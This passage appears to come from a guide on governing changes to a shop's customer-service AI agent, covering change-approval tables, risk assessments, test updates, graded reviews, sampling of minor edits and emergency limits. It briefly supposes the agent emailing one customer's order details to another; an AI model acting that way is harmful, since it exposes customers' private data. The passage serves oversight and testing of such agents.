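| New wording for R4 | P, `hand_to_staff`, A4 | All prompt tests | Approval record | A second developer, under the advance plan |
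| Limit raised to 100 euros | P, R3, R4, `issue_refund`, A2, A3, A4 | Text check, and requests on both sides of the limit | P, R3, tool description, A2, A3, A4, approval record | Head of customer service |
| New tool, `send_email` | None yet; new links to P, R5 and the risk assessment | All agent tests, plus new ones for recipients and contents | P, prompt, tool list, risk assessment, trace matrix, approval record | Head of customer service and whoever is responsible for customer data |
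| New model | Every rule, A1 and A4 | All agent tests, with the old prompt first | Approval record; prompt and A1 if the results require it | Head of customer service, after seeing the results |

Adding the email tool makes the risk assessment incomplete, because the agent could now send one customer's order details to another. The existing entries, A1 to A4, concern refunds and are still true, so a program that looks for outdated statements would find nothing wrong. The shop needs to add this risk as A5 and write a new rule, such as "Send email only to the address on the order." R5 also matters more, since a promised delivery date would now be in writing.

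The new tool could also make an old test fail. The test at the refund limit passes only if the agent uses `issue_refund` and no other tool after looking up the order. If the agent also emails a confirmation, the test fails, even though the customer may welcome the email. Before anyone changes the test, somebody has to decide whether the shop wants these confirmations.

When the shop switches to a new model, the gaps in its trace matrix show where to test most. The refund tool will still enforce R3, but R2 and R5 depend on the model, so they need the most test conversations. Staff should also read some of the replies, because the old model may have done useful things that nobody wrote down.

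### Does every edit need a review?

Someone at the shop will object that this is a lot of procedure for a customer-service agent. If even punctuation changes need a manager's signature, useful corrections wait for days, which gives people a reason to bypass the process. The manager also learns to sign without reading. The Nimrod's safety case passed its approvals even though the independent adviser had read none of the reports.

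Grading changes by risk can give approvers more time for the riskier ones. Suppose the shop makes 200 edits a year and the head of customer service spends 20 minutes on each, or about 67 hours a year. If 160 of the edits need only tests and review by a second developer, she can spend 100 minutes on each of the other 40 in the same total time. That lets her read the risk assessment properly and question the developer.

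The main argument against grading changes is that people will get the grades wrong. Developers who want a change to go live have a reason to call it minor, and the effects of a prompt edit are hard to predict. AWS warns against treating prompts and safety settings as low-risk and skipping approval, and says changes to them should get the same review as code changes. For most teams, that means review by a colleague, not a manager. Even a light review has benefits, since the developers Paixão and colleagues studied explained their prompt changes far more often in pull requests than outside them.

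So every edit should get tests and a second reader, and the grade should decide only who else must approve it. A program can set the minimum grade by sending any edit that touches a number, a tool, a permission or the model's name to the head of customer service. The developer can raise the grade but not lower it. The program would miss a rewording that changes the meaning, so she should also check a random sample of the minor edits. If eight of the 160 minor edits were wrongly graded, a sample of 16 would have about a 58% chance of including at least one. Over a year or two, sampling at that rate would show whether the grading works, but it wouldn't catch every mistake.

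Automatic tests can also reduce waiting. OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has introduced evaluations that it can run more frequently.

Emergencies need a separate rule. If the refund tool starts issuing double refunds at two in the morning, a developer should be able to set the limit to zero without waiting for approval, and correct the documents the next day. The usual problem with such fixes, which AWS mentions, is that nobody reverses them. The shop could let any developer tighten a limit immediately but require approval to loosen one. The emergency setting could also trigger an alarm every 24 hours until the head of customer service either approves it or restores the old limit.
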